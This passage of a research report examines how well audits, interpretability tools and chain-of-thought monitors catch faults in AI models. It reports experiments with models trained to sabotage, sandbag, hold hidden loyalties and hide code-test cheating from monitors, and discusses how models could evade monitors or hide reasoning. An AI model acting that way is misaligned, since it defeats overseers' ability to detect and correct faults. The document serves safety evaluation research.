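More evidence can also make the important parts harder to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a lighter version of Anthropic's usual audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. The agent's report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A researcher who read some of the most suspicious transcripts identified all five models correctly within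 two hours.

The agent had almost always noticed the sabotage in individual transcripts. But the models that weren't sabotaging also behaved erratically in this game, and averaging the agent's scores and summarising thousands of transcripts obscured the few damning ones. A couple of hours of human reading probably helped more here than another thousand transcripts would have. The sabotaging models were also easy to catch because they made no effort to hide, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

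Extra questions may not help an auditor find a well-hidden fault unless the auditor knows what to look for. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that five black-box techniques never found a planted loyalty at the three lowest levels of auditor knowledge, even when the auditors knew what would trigger it.

In the sandbagging game, the difficulty of the fault also mattered more than the hours spent. In the trial game, which used simpler models, auditors using black-box methods caught one of two sandbaggers in 40 person-hours and raised no false alarms. Auditors in the main game had four times as long and did worse. When they were then allowed to train the models, they caught Cedar with only half as many additional hours. Access seems to have helped more than time here, although by then they had studied Cedar for weeks of combined work.

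### Planted faults and natural ones

Audit games can mislead if planted faults are easier or harder to find than those that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their planted faults were easier to find with some tools. They trained each model narrowly on one behaviour, and earlier research had found that such training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal representations. A fault that emerged gradually from long and varied training might be more diffuse.

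*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, also predicts that natural deception will be harder to detect. Researchers who train a model to deceive choose its strategy, so they know roughly what it will do, whereas a model that became deceptive by accident could deceive in ways nobody had thought of.

A model that decided for itself to sandbag might be easier to detect than Cedar and Oak. Taylor and colleagues trained those two to underperform automatically, so neither had to reason about when to do it. A model that chose to sandbag would probably have to think about which tasks to fail and how badly, and an auditor might read this in its chain of thought or detect it with a probe. But it might also adapt to resist the training that exposed Cedar, and nobody can yet say which effect would be larger.

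The way researchers plant a fault can change which auditing tools seem to work. Wang and colleagues re-examined models from Pando, the earlier study with planted decision rules. One of the released models had learned to answer only yes or no, and gave no reasons when asked. A version retrained with the same rule could still hold a conversation, and auditing it was more successful. Anyone who compared tools on only the first version would have underestimated how well simply asking the model works. The logit lens, a white-box tool that translates a model's intermediate calculations into words, also worked better after retraining, with the largest improvement on the models that regained the most general ability.

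Among Sheshadri and colleagues' models, the average success rate across tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the model was trained. That difference is larger than the one between ordinary chat and the best tool. Evaluators should be cautious about applying any of these detection rates to a real model, because any faults it has came from a different kind of training.

### An experiment that could settle the question

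None of these studies varied access and effort separately. Taylor and colleagues gave the same team more access after it had spent 160 hours on the models. Sheshadri and colleagues changed the tools but gave every investigation about the same budget. A decisive experiment would test every combination of several access levels and several budgets on the same set of models.

Researchers could plant faults in half of a large set of models, using several different methods. They could then randomly assign each auditor one of four levels of access: outputs only, outputs with the chain of thought, activations as well, or permission to train the model too. They would also randomly assign each auditor a time budget, from perhaps 10 to 640 hours per model. No auditor should examine the same model twice, because what they learned the first time would carry over. The people planting faults should be free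 to train the models against every kind of detection or none, so that the rules don't favour one side.

The results would show whether extra effort closes the gap. The table gives two invented outcomes for the share of faults that auditors find.

| Hours per model | With internals | Without internals, if effort can replace access | Without internals, if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
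| 40 | 75% | 50% | 35% |
| 160 | 90% | 75% | 38% |
| 640 | 95% | 90% | 39% |

In the third column, auditors without access always need four times as long to find as many faults as auditors with access, so a regulator could ask for four times the auditing effort on an opaque model. In the last column, auditors gain almost nothing after the first 40 hours. However much a developer spent, a clean audit would cut the odds of a fault by a factor of only about 1.6, far short of the factor of 11 that separates A from B.

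The researchers would have to count false alarms too, because a high detection rate is worth little if auditors accuse most innocent models, as they did in the sandbagging game. The researchers would also need to prepare each kind of tool to a similar degree. Otherwise, any difference in results might only reflect that one kind had received more work.

An experiment on this scale would be too expensive with human auditors alone. Distinguishing a detection rate of 50% from one of 70% takes about 90 audits of faulty models in each group, by the usual statistical standards. Sixteen combinations of access and budget would therefore require 1,440 audits of faulty models, plus another 1,440 of models without faults. With budgets of 10, 40, 160 and 640 hours, the audits would take one person roughly 300 years of full-time work.

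AI agents could do most of the auditing. Sheshadri and colleagues' design already involved more than 11,000 investigations, though many were of the same model. Repeated audits of one model reveal less than audits of different ones, so the main expense would be making hundreds of distinct models. People could audit a small sample of them to check whether agents underestimate what a careful reader would find, as they did with Anthropic's saboteurs.

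Hiding an ordinary model's internals from some auditors would simulate a developer refusing access, but not a model designed to reason in an unreadable form, which might also behave differently or learn different faults. To study that case, researchers could plant the same faults in two models of similar ability, one that reasons in text and one that reasons in unreadable internal states. They could then measure how many more hours auditors need for the second model, and which of its faults they never find.

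## How far evidence from inspection can be trusted

Extra verification only has to raise confidence in the opaque Model B to the level that evaluators have in the inspected Model A. The running example assumed that A's inspection was very good, missing only 1 fault in 11 and so lowering A's risk from 10% to 1%. The audit games give this assumption little support. If real inspections miss more faults, evaluators should have less confidence in A, and B needs less extra verification to match A.

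### How the gap depends on what inspection misses

Suppose an inspection misses a fraction *m* of faulty models and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of sound ones. When a model passes, its odds of having a fault become

starting odds × *m* / (1 − *f*).

The table assumes a starting risk of 10%, no false alarms, and a fault that shows in 1 test in 1,000.

| Faults the inspection misses | A's risk after passing | Clean tests B needs to match A |
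|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 4,600 |
| 1 in 11 | 1% | 2,400 |
| 1 in 2 | 5.3% | 690 |
| 9 in 10 | 9.1% | 105 |
| All | 10% | 0 |

If the inspection misses half of all faults, B can match A by passing about 690 tests. The gap is this small only because A is riskier than it looked, and so few tests can close it only if they reveal the fault fairly often. For a fault that shows once in a million uses, B would have to pass about 690,000 tests to match even this mediocre inspection.

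False alarms make a pass less informative. An inspection that misses half of the faulty models and flags half of the sound ones is no better than tossing a coin, so a pass leaves A's risk at 10%.

Doubt about whether the inspection method works also raises the estimated risk. Suppose evaluators are 90% sure that their inspection misses 1 fault in 11, but think there is a 10% chance that it can't detect this kind of fault at all. The average miss rate is then 2 in 11, and A's risk is about 2% instead of 1%.

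A regulator who overrates inspection can end up with a readable model, A, that is more dangerous than the opaque one, B. To reach 99.9% confidence, a regulator who believes inspection misses 1 in 11 faults will ask for 2,311 clean tests from A and 4,708 from B. If inspection actually misses half of all faults, A's risk after its tests is about 0.55%, more than five times B's 0.1%. A would have needed 4,015 clean tests to reach 99.9% confidence.

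### What interpretability tools leave unexamined

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. He sees no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking, but he still expects partial understanding to be useful alongside other methods.

It is especially hard to show that something is absent from a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the hypothetical example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no "deception circuit", meaning a group of connected components that together produce deceptive behaviour. Such a circuit could be in the other 70%. If it is equally likely to be anywhere, the inspection misses at least 70% of such faults. A's risk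 would then be at least 7.2%, and B could match that with about 360 tests. In practice, evaluators would also struggle to say what fraction they had examined.

Inspection can be misleading even about the parts of a model it covers. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into labelled features, may reproduce a model's activations accurately but compute them differently. A circuit that accounts for a behaviour on the test examples may fail to account for it in unusual cases, or may omit backup pathways. A feature with a sensible label may have no effect on what the model does next.

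Careful inspection can still produce an incomplete explanation. In 2023, researchers explained how some small networks had learned to solve a type of problem from abstract algebra. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third team later showed that both were incomplete. Barez and colleagues conclude that people should treat such findings as the best explanation of the current evidence and recognise that later work may revise them. They want inspectors to say how much they examined and limit their claims to that. For example, inspectors could report that they found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of scores for influence on the output.

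Probes are quicker to use, but they only detect a pattern that accompanies a behaviour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that purely correlational techniques like these "don't give much confidence". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that some developers nevertheless use interpretability to supplement their alignment evaluations, but it leaves open whether new techniques have practical advantages over existing ones.

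Even imperfect inspection might be more trustworthy than a model's answers. Developers put a lot of training into making those answers sound helpful and harmless, and usually much less into how the model's activations look, so a model could learn to sound harmless without learning to hide the internal signs of a fault. This advantage could disappear if developers trained a model until their own probes stopped detecting faults. Barez and colleagues list models learning to evade internal monitors among the unsolved problems. Developers who want to rely on an inspection method therefore have a reason to keep it out of training.

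Another reply is that inspectors don't need to examine everything if they only want to know whether deception is increasing from one model to the next. A rise in detected deception would be worth knowing about, but a fall could mean either that models had become more honest or that they had become better at hiding deception. Inspectors who examine only part of a model might not be able to tell which.

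### Information that never reaches the answer

Inspectors can also correctly identify what a model represents and still mispredict what it will do. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran the clinical study behind the 53-point gap that Konrad and colleagues cite. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, 400 patient cases, of which doctors had judged 144 hazardous. The model's answers flagged 65 of the 144 (45.1%), although a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 98.2%.

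The two percentages measure different things, so the 53-point difference between them is hard to interpret. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random hazardous case above a random harmless one, while the model's score is the share of hazards it flagged. The researchers also identified the model's flags by searching its answers for keywords, which missed some warnings, such as advice to contact the patient's doctor. A better search raised the model's detection rate to 72.9%, which cuts the difference to about 25 points.

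The choice of cases may have helped the probe. A doctor had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, but 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only whether a doctor had written the case would score about 83%. The probe did much better, but some of its success could come from differences in writing style.

Even so, the study is a useful warning about relying on inspection. The model did not reliably warn patients, although an inspector might have expected it to after finding that its activations distinguished hazards so well. To predict what a model will do, evaluators have to know whether it uses the information it represents, and they usually need to run it to find out.

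### What written reasoning can support

Evaluators may call a model inspectable because they can read its chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* reports that about a quarter of the papers it surveyed on chain-of-thought reasoning treated that text as evidence of interpretability. But Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models sometimes used a hint to reach an answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. In those cases, an evaluator who read only the reasoning would not have known that the hint determined the answer.

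A chain of thought can reveal a fault only if the model writes down the relevant reasoning and the reader notices what is wrong with it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evaluators need separate evidence for each condition. Faithfulness is whether the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability, in their sense, is whether a particular monitor can detect a particular behaviour better than a simple baseline can.

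Weaknesses at the two steps compound. Suppose a faulty model's reasoning shows the fault 80% of the time, and a monitor notices 80% of those cases. Reading the reasoning then catches 64% of faults and misses 36%. A's risk would be about 3.8%, and B could match it with about 1,000 tests.

Li and colleagues tested a jury of three OpenAI models as monitors of a model's analyses of security flaws in computer code. The jury saw the code, the model's reasoning, its final answer and the correct answer, then judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. On 59 cases from the main model tested, the jury was right 42% of the time. Calling every analysis correct would have been right 53% of the time. Across three models, the jury recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

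In one case, the model claimed that null characters hidden in text would make a program reserve too little memory. All three jurors accepted this, but the flaw couldn't occur because the functions involved all stop at the same null character. The model's reasoning was fully visible, and two human experts given the same material agreed moderately well with each other across the cases, so the main weakness was probably in the jurors.

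A monitor can also succeed without showing that the reasoning it reads is faithful. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues added a line to factual questions saying that an expert endorsed a particular wrong answer. In a balanced sample of 22 cases, a monitor correctly judged every time whether the model had switched to that answer, but a rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well. Of the reasoning texts they examined, 73% mentioned the expert, yet all seven attempts to find a compact mechanism inside the model that controlled the effect failed. The monitor would still be useful for flagging answers swayed by the endorsement, but its record doesn't establish that the reasoning accurately describes how the model chose them.

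Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about a model's reasoning should list the steps between the model's computation and the monitor's verdict, and mark each one as supported, unsupported or assumed. If any step is unsupported, the conclusion doesn't follow, and if any step is assumed, the conclusion depends on that assumption. An evaluator who applied this to Model A might find that the claim "we read its reasoning and saw nothing wrong" depends on two untested steps.

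Developers can also weaken this evidence by training on it. Bengio and colleagues report that models trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead. A harmless-looking chain of thought from such a model would deserve less weight than one from a model whose developer had not trained on its reasoning.

### How people use what they see

Inspection depends on people as well as tools, and greater transparency doesn't always help them. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants saw models that made identical predictions. Some participants could see how the model worked while others had a black box, and the models used either few or many pieces of information.

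Participants who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. When the model made a sizable mistake, participants who could see inside it were worse at noticing and correcting the mistake, apparently because they had too much information.

These participants were using a model's predictions, whereas an auditor looks for faults and has more time and better tools, so the result is weak evidence about professional audits. It is stronger evidence against assuming that a bank clerk or a nurse will catch more errors when the software shows how it reached its answer. If simple models overloaded people, reading thousands of features from a large network could easily do the same.

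An explanation can also convince readers because it matches what they already believed. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that this can create a false sense of security. It notes that some tools for showing which parts of an image a model relied on will highlight the edges of objects whichever model they are explaining. An inspector who expected the model to rely on outlines would take the picture as confirmation. One safeguard is to run the tool on a model with random weights and distrust any explanation that is much the same as the one for the real model.

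Someone who uses an explanation to decide whether to trust a model must first decide whether to trust the explanation, which Shen calls a second-order trust problem. A human reviewer doesn't remove this problem. Bengio and colleagues note that human oversight is limited by automation bias, the tendency to defer to what a machine produces, and by how fast people can make decisions.

Evaluators should therefore measure the miss rate of the whole inspection, including the people who carry it out, rather than infer it from how clear the explanations seem. They could do this with an audit game that mixes faulty and sound models. As before, finding all of 32 faulty models would be enough to support the 1-in-11 figure. If the inspectors missed one, they would need to find 50 out of 51. The sound models would show how often the inspectors raise false alarms.

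### Why an unreliable inspection can still be useful

An inspection can be worth doing even if it is unreliable on its own. Its value depends partly on whether it fails in the same cases as the tests.

In the earlier example, a faulty model had a 20% chance of being able to hide its fault from every test, so clean tests could never lower B's risk below about 2.2%. If evaluators could also inspect a model like B, using a method that misses half of all faults, the lowest possible risk would fall to 1.1%. This assumes that the inspection's misses are independent of whether the model can hide its fault from tests.

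Inspection helps less if the same abilities help a model evade both tests and inspection. If inspection misses 80% of the faults that tests can't reveal, the lowest possible risk falls only to about 1.7%.

An inspection that misses half of all faults is easy to replace with more tests if tests can reveal the faults, but this may be impossible if a model can hide from every test. B's developer would then have to find other evidence that doesn't fail in the same cases as the tests, such as records from training or monitoring during real use.

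Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as an independent monitor for their medical model. The probe would flag cases where the model was likely to be wrong, and a person would review them. This could work even though the model failed to act on the information in its activations, because the probe reads the activations directly. The probe would need validation on real messages, though, since only 12 of the 144 hazardous cases in the study came from actual patients.

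A weak inspection can also be informative when it finds something. Suppose a model has a 10% starting risk of a fault, and the inspection misses half of all faults but flags only 1% of sound models. A pass lowers the risk only to 5.3%, but a flag raises it to about 85%. If the false-alarm rate were 10%, a flag would raise the risk only to 36%, and evaluators would want a test that confirmed the fault before they acted on it.

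Inspection may also help developers find the cause of a fault and repair it, which no number of passed tests can do. The evidence for repairs is mixed so far. Basu and colleagues tried four ways of using model internals to correct missed hazards. The most successful was to push Qwen's activations strongly in a direction associated with correct detection, which corrected 19 of the 79 cases the model had missed but introduced errors in 4 of the 65 it had got right. Another method identified 3,695 features associated with hazards, but when the researchers set the 20 strongest to the levels seen in correct answers, none of the model's verdicts changed. They didn't try retraining the model, which might work better.

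Barez and colleagues report that adjustments to activations often work less well on tasks other than the ones researchers used to develop them. Newer methods of editing weights do less damage to a model's other abilities than early ones did. But if a developer removes the circuit behind a deceptive behaviour, the model may still produce that behaviour through a backup route. A repaired model therefore needs new tests, and knowing the cause of the fault helps evaluators choose inputs that would reveal a failed repair.

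## Whether opacity can be measured and reduced

A regulator who wants more tests from the opaque Model B than from the inspected Model A has to decide how many more. Most real models fall somewhere between A and the wholly uninspected B of the running example. Suppose evaluators can read part of B's reasoning and this reveals half of all faults, while A's inspection reveals 10 in 11. If both models started with the same odds of a fault and both pass inspections that never raise false alarms, B's odds of a fault are 5.5 times A's. For a fault that shows once in 1,000 tests, B needs about 1,700 extra clean tests to match A, instead of the 2,400 it would need without any inspection.

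This calculation needs a miss rate for each model, which evaluators can estimate only by planting faults and counting how many they find. Researchers have therefore looked for quicker ways to measure opacity. A developer could also spend the money on making B easier to inspect, so that it needs less extra testing.

### Counting the steps that nobody can read

An ordinary language model can do only a limited amount of computation between one token and the next. The computation passes up through a fixed stack of layers, and a result from the top can return to the bottom only as a written token. If a problem needs a long series of steps, each depending on the one before, the model has to write some of them down. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind based a measure called opaque serial depth on this observation in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial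 Depth*.

They break a network into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and trace how each result feeds into later operations. They then mark the states that people can read and look for the longest path that avoids them. Operations that can run at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a computer can add two pairs at once and then add the totals.

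Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

| Part of the network | Steps on the longest path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply, apply the activation function | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply, add twice, apply the activation function | 4 |
| Output | Multiply, add twice | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

The strict definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that gives the same outputs, because a programmer could pad any calculation with needless steps. Nobody can generally find that circuit for a large network, so the published figures are upper bounds. For the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log<sub>2</sub> *T* steps, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text. With 131,072 tokens, the bound is 11,662 steps, and halving the text lowers it by only 20.

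A change of architecture can have a much larger effect. Recurrent designs pass an internal state from each token to the next, so the longest unreadable path can run the whole length of the text. For a recurrent model with 50 layers, 4,096 numbers per activation and 131,072 tokens, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' formulas give a depth roughly a thousand times greater than for an ordinary design, ignoring constant factors. If a model also keeps a memory that people can't read, its depth has no limit, because any amount of earlier computation could have gone into that memory.

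Depth limits how much hidden reasoning a model could do in sequence, but a model may use little of what its design allows. Depth also can't be converted directly into a number of tests, because doubling it doesn't double the odds of a fault, and doesn't necessarily double the number of faults an inspector misses.

### What counts as a readable state

The result depends heavily on which states the assessor marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide whether a state is readable. The assessor can check whether people who see only that state can answer questions about the model's reasoning, or look at what training rewarded. If training mainly taught the model to imitate human writing at that point, its words there probably mean roughly what they seem to mean. This argument weakens as other rewards influence the text more.

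Sheffield and colleagues have since proposed a stricter rule that leaves less to judgement. A state counts as readable only if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, computer code or images. The designers mustn't then add outputs that have no such meaning, and they mustn't alter the model so that it treats the words as another kind of data. Without the last condition, a developer could build a model that reasons in unreadable numbers, encodes them as English words and decodes them at the next step, and it would count as readable even though the words would be useless to a reader.

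This rule deliberately ignores ordinary training after that first stage. If reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, turned the model's reasoning into gibberish, its depth would stay the same. Sheffield and colleagues therefore want developers to report depth alongside direct tests of monitorability (how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, actions or internals). They also want to know when a developer has trained a shallow model on the outputs of a deep one, because the shallow model might pick up skills it could hardly have learned alone, such as hiding messages in innocent-looking text.

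Among models with public weights, they find that depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. If depth in ordinary designs keeps growing this slowly, it would not on its own give a regulator much reason to demand many more tests each year. Measuring depth would be much more useful for detecting a sudden change of design.

### What models can leave out or rewrite

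Evaluators can also measure opacity by testing a model's behaviour. One test measures how well a model solves problems when it isn't allowed to write any reasoning. If it can plan without writing, someone who reads its reasoning may never see the plan. Another test measures controllability, which is how well a model can change its written reasoning on request. A model that can do this might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of the text.

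OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) describes more than 13,000 tasks that test whether models can control their reasoning. Each combines a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain keywords. The 13 models in the study complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Many wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised compliance only slightly.

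Those scores soon went out of date. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9% of cases with reasoning of moderate length. OpenAI's chief scientist put the depth of its computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so a regulator who tracked only depth would have missed the change.

Controllability also has weaknesses as a measure. Writing in lowercase is very different from hiding a plan to cause harm, and OpenAI acknowledges that the tasks could overestimate or underestimate the relevant ability. A model that recognised the test could also fail on purpose. Even an accurate score may not predict evasion. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that in some of OpenAI's later tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor.

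### Why written reasoning may become less informative

In a later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) tracked both behavioural measures through the stages of building a model. They found that models solve more problems without written reasoning after better initial training, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. They call both measures imperfect, but conclude that the two together are evidence that models become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

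The finding on reinforcement learning seems to conflict with OpenAI's first study, in which a small open model lost more than nine tenths of its controllability during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Both results could be right, because the new finding is only that such training can increase controllability. The effect may depend on what the training rewards, and a model that learns to follow detailed instructions might well become better at following instructions about its own reasoning. Until someone works this out, a regulator can't infer a model's controllability from the amount of reinforcement learning it has had.

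The effect of initial training is more worrying, because developers can't avoid it without giving up the progress they want. They measure the quality of that training by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives the company's own figures, on a logarithmic scale, as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for its recent models. If better prediction also improves unwritten reasoning, each new generation of models will tend to be more opaque than the last, even if nobody changes the architecture or tries to conceal anything.

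OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and stay within them until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives a successor to monitors that read the chain of thought as an example of what developers would need first. Unlike under compensatory treatment, more testing of the same kind wouldn't let a developer past the limit.

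Developers can also damage written reasoning by accident. OpenAI found that it had unintentionally graded some models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, which might have taught the models to write what the grader liked. It investigated and concluded that the effect on monitorability was probably not substantial. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer thought the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

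Grading the reasoning text doesn't always do harm. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* describes a case in which a model can write high-scoring reasoning only by doing that reasoning, which also improves its answer. The reward then keeps the text useful. Classifying rewards this way predicted how monitorable models became in two small experiments, one on inserting backdoors into code and the other on tracking coin flips. The classification would have to work in much more varied training before a developer could rely on it.

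### Making a hidden state readable

The DiffusionGemma study is an unusually detailed attempt to make an opaque design easier to inspect. Engels and colleagues compared the model with the ordinary Gemma 4 model that Google DeepMind adapted to make it. If nobody can read what passes between DiffusionGemma's revisions of a block of text, the upper bound on its depth is 608,016, which is 28.6 times Gemma 4's 21,235. That figure assumes 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, so the ratio in ordinary use is nearer ten.

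DiffusionGemma calculates the probability of each token in its vocabulary for every position in the block. The model represents each token as a list of numbers. It averages these lists, weighting each by its token's probability, and passes the average to the next revision. If it gives "cat" a probability of 70% and "dog" 30%, it passes on a blend of the two lists. This design keeps the hidden numbers close to those for real words, which made the researchers' task much easier.

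They reduced these numbers to a few candidate tokens per position by keeping either the eight most probable tokens or only those with a probability above 3%, and flattening the rest. Neither rule hurt the benchmark scores. Counting the tokens they kept as readable lowers the bound to 23,571, which gives the ratio of 1.1.

The tokens kept under the 3% rule were easier to read. On 800 prompts from real users, more than 85% of them matched or resembled the final text at or near their position, even in the earliest revisions. The other rule always keeps eight tokens. Late in the process, when the model assigned nearly all the probability to one, the other seven looked like noise, but Engels and colleagues couldn't rule out that they carried hidden reasoning.

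An average benchmark score is weak evidence about a rare fault, though. A model could do without the discarded numbers on nearly every problem and still use them in the one situation where it misbehaves. A developer could reduce this risk by releasing the restricted version of the model, which doesn't pass those numbers between revisions. It would still pass the probabilities of the surviving tokens, which could carry some hidden information.

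The researchers also tested monitorability directly. In some tests, they changed the prompt in a way that affected the model's answer, then checked whether a monitor could infer this from what the model wrote. In others, they used problems with only a few possible routes to a solution and checked whether the monitor could find evidence of one. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored about the same, even though DiffusionGemma's reasoning was shorter, and shorter reasoning is usually harder to monitor.

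But most of the reasoning in these tests was spread over many blocks, which DiffusionGemma writes in order, as an ordinary model writes its tokens. Reasoning within a single block may be harder to monitor, but nobody has measured this. A future model with much larger blocks could do far more of its reasoning within one block.

### How DiffusionGemma reaches its answers

Someone can read each draft without knowing how the model got from one draft to the next. When Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma for a two-sentence explanation of photosynthesis, after one revision it had fixed the approximate length of its answer but not the content. When they asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to answer first and explain afterwards, it first wrote 9, then filled in the explanation, then went back and changed the answer to 8.

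In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to continue a number sequence but to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate later numbers, and only then replaced it with "Gold". The finished text did not contain the digit that the model had needed for its calculation, so a monitor would have to read the drafts to see it.

With 12 to 16 revisions, a monitor that reads the drafts must process 12 to 16 times as much text, even if it reads only one candidate token per position at each revision. It may also be hard to work out which tokens influenced which. The researchers saw the model keep a one-digit and a two-digit answer as candidates at the same time, with the rest of the sentence shifted by one place to fit each. They found this only for spacing, and don't know whether the model can hold two quite different plans in the same way.

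Engels and colleagues warn that another model might pass on numbers unlike those for real words, and that heavy reinforcement learning might make the numbers harder to read even in this design. They also admit that calling a state readable can be wrong, since ordinary written reasoning sometimes misleads too.

The reduction to 1.1 might not count at all under the stricter rule from Sheffield and colleagues. That rule excludes states that blend several tokens, because such blends have no clear counterpart in human language. On a plain reading, it excludes the numbers that DiffusionGemma passes between revisions, even after the restriction. A regulator who set extra requirements by depth might therefore treat DiffusionGemma almost like an ordinary model or as one of the more opaque designs in use, depending on the rule.

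Work of this kind can still be a better use of money than tests. In the previous section's example, an inspection that missed half of all faults gave as much assurance as about 690,000 clean tests for a fault that shows once in a million uses. At £1 per test, those tests would cost £690,000 for each new version of a model. If £2 million of research made every version of a design that inspectable, and each inspection cost little, the research would pay for itself by the third version.

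### The price of readable reasoning

A developer can also choose a model that needs to write longer chains of thought, which *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) reports are typically easier to monitor.

A smaller model that reasons at length is therefore an alternative to a larger one that writes little. According to Inc. Russia's summary of OpenAI's earlier research, the smaller model can sometimes do as well and is easier to monitor, but needs more computing. Suppose a model a quarter of the size needs six times as many tokens to match the larger one. If computing is proportional to size multiplied by tokens, each answer takes one and a half times as much computing.

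Developers pay this cost on every request, but they pay for tests only once per version. In the earlier example, replacing A's inspection took 2.4 million tests, or £2.4 million, for a fault that appears once in a million uses. If the readable model adds a penny to each request, it costs more than those tests after 240 million requests. A chatbot with a billion requests a day passes that number in under six hours, while a specialist system with 100,000 a day takes more than six years. Readable models are therefore most affordable in systems that people use rarely, including some where a single failure would be a disaster.

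The comparison assumes that tests would reveal the fault. If a faulty model can pass every test, no amount of testing is worth as much as readable reasoning, and the extra penny may be worth paying even for the chatbot.

Evaluators can sometimes get more information from a model without replacing it. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors did better when researchers asked the model follow-up questions and showed the monitor the model's reasoning behind its replies. This extra verification effort goes into inspection, and it does not help with a model that writes no readable reasoning.

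### Training a model to show more of its reasoning

Researchers have also tried to train models to write more informative reasoning. Earlier attempts rewarded a model when a monitor judged it correctly, but the gains were small and inconsistent, and rewards based on one monitor could teach a model to evade it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) train without a monitor, rewarding the model when its reasoning makes its answer easier to predict.

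For each question, they collect several pairs of reasoning and answer from the model. They then calculate how probable each answer would be after its own reasoning, and after each of the other reasoning texts. The reward is

*r* = [ln *P*(answer after its own reasoning) − ln(average *P* over all the reasoning texts)] / length of the answer.

Suppose an answer has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning text and 10%, 5% and 5% after three other texts, so the average across all four is 25%. The reward, before it is divided by length, is ln(80/25), or about 1.16. If the answer were 80% likely after all four texts, the reward would be zero, because a reader would learn no more about the answer from its own reasoning than from the other texts.

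A model might earn this reward by inventing a private code, in which an odd phrase stands for an answer. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by penalising the model if it starts drawing different answers from the same reasoning. They also concentrate on the least informative texts, so the model can't raise its score just by improving texts that were already clear.

They first tried to restore the monitorability a model loses when it is trained to reason more briefly to save money. After they trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, in this way, its monitorability on a set of science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4, as graded by another model. Their method for restoring it recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the saving in tokens. On a set of mathematics problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the saving.

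A harder case was a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide the cheating from a monitor. It wrote code that passed the tests it had seen but failed others.

| Training | Solutions that cheat | Solutions that really work | Cheating the monitor catches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for informative reasoning, with the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
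| The same reward, without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

Before this training, the monitor's approval was uninformative, since 86% of the solutions it approved were cheats, the same share as among all solutions. After training with the penalty, 27% of all solutions and 19% of approved solutions were cheats. Most of the drop from 86% to 19% therefore came from the model cheating less often rather than from better monitoring. The monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the cheating.

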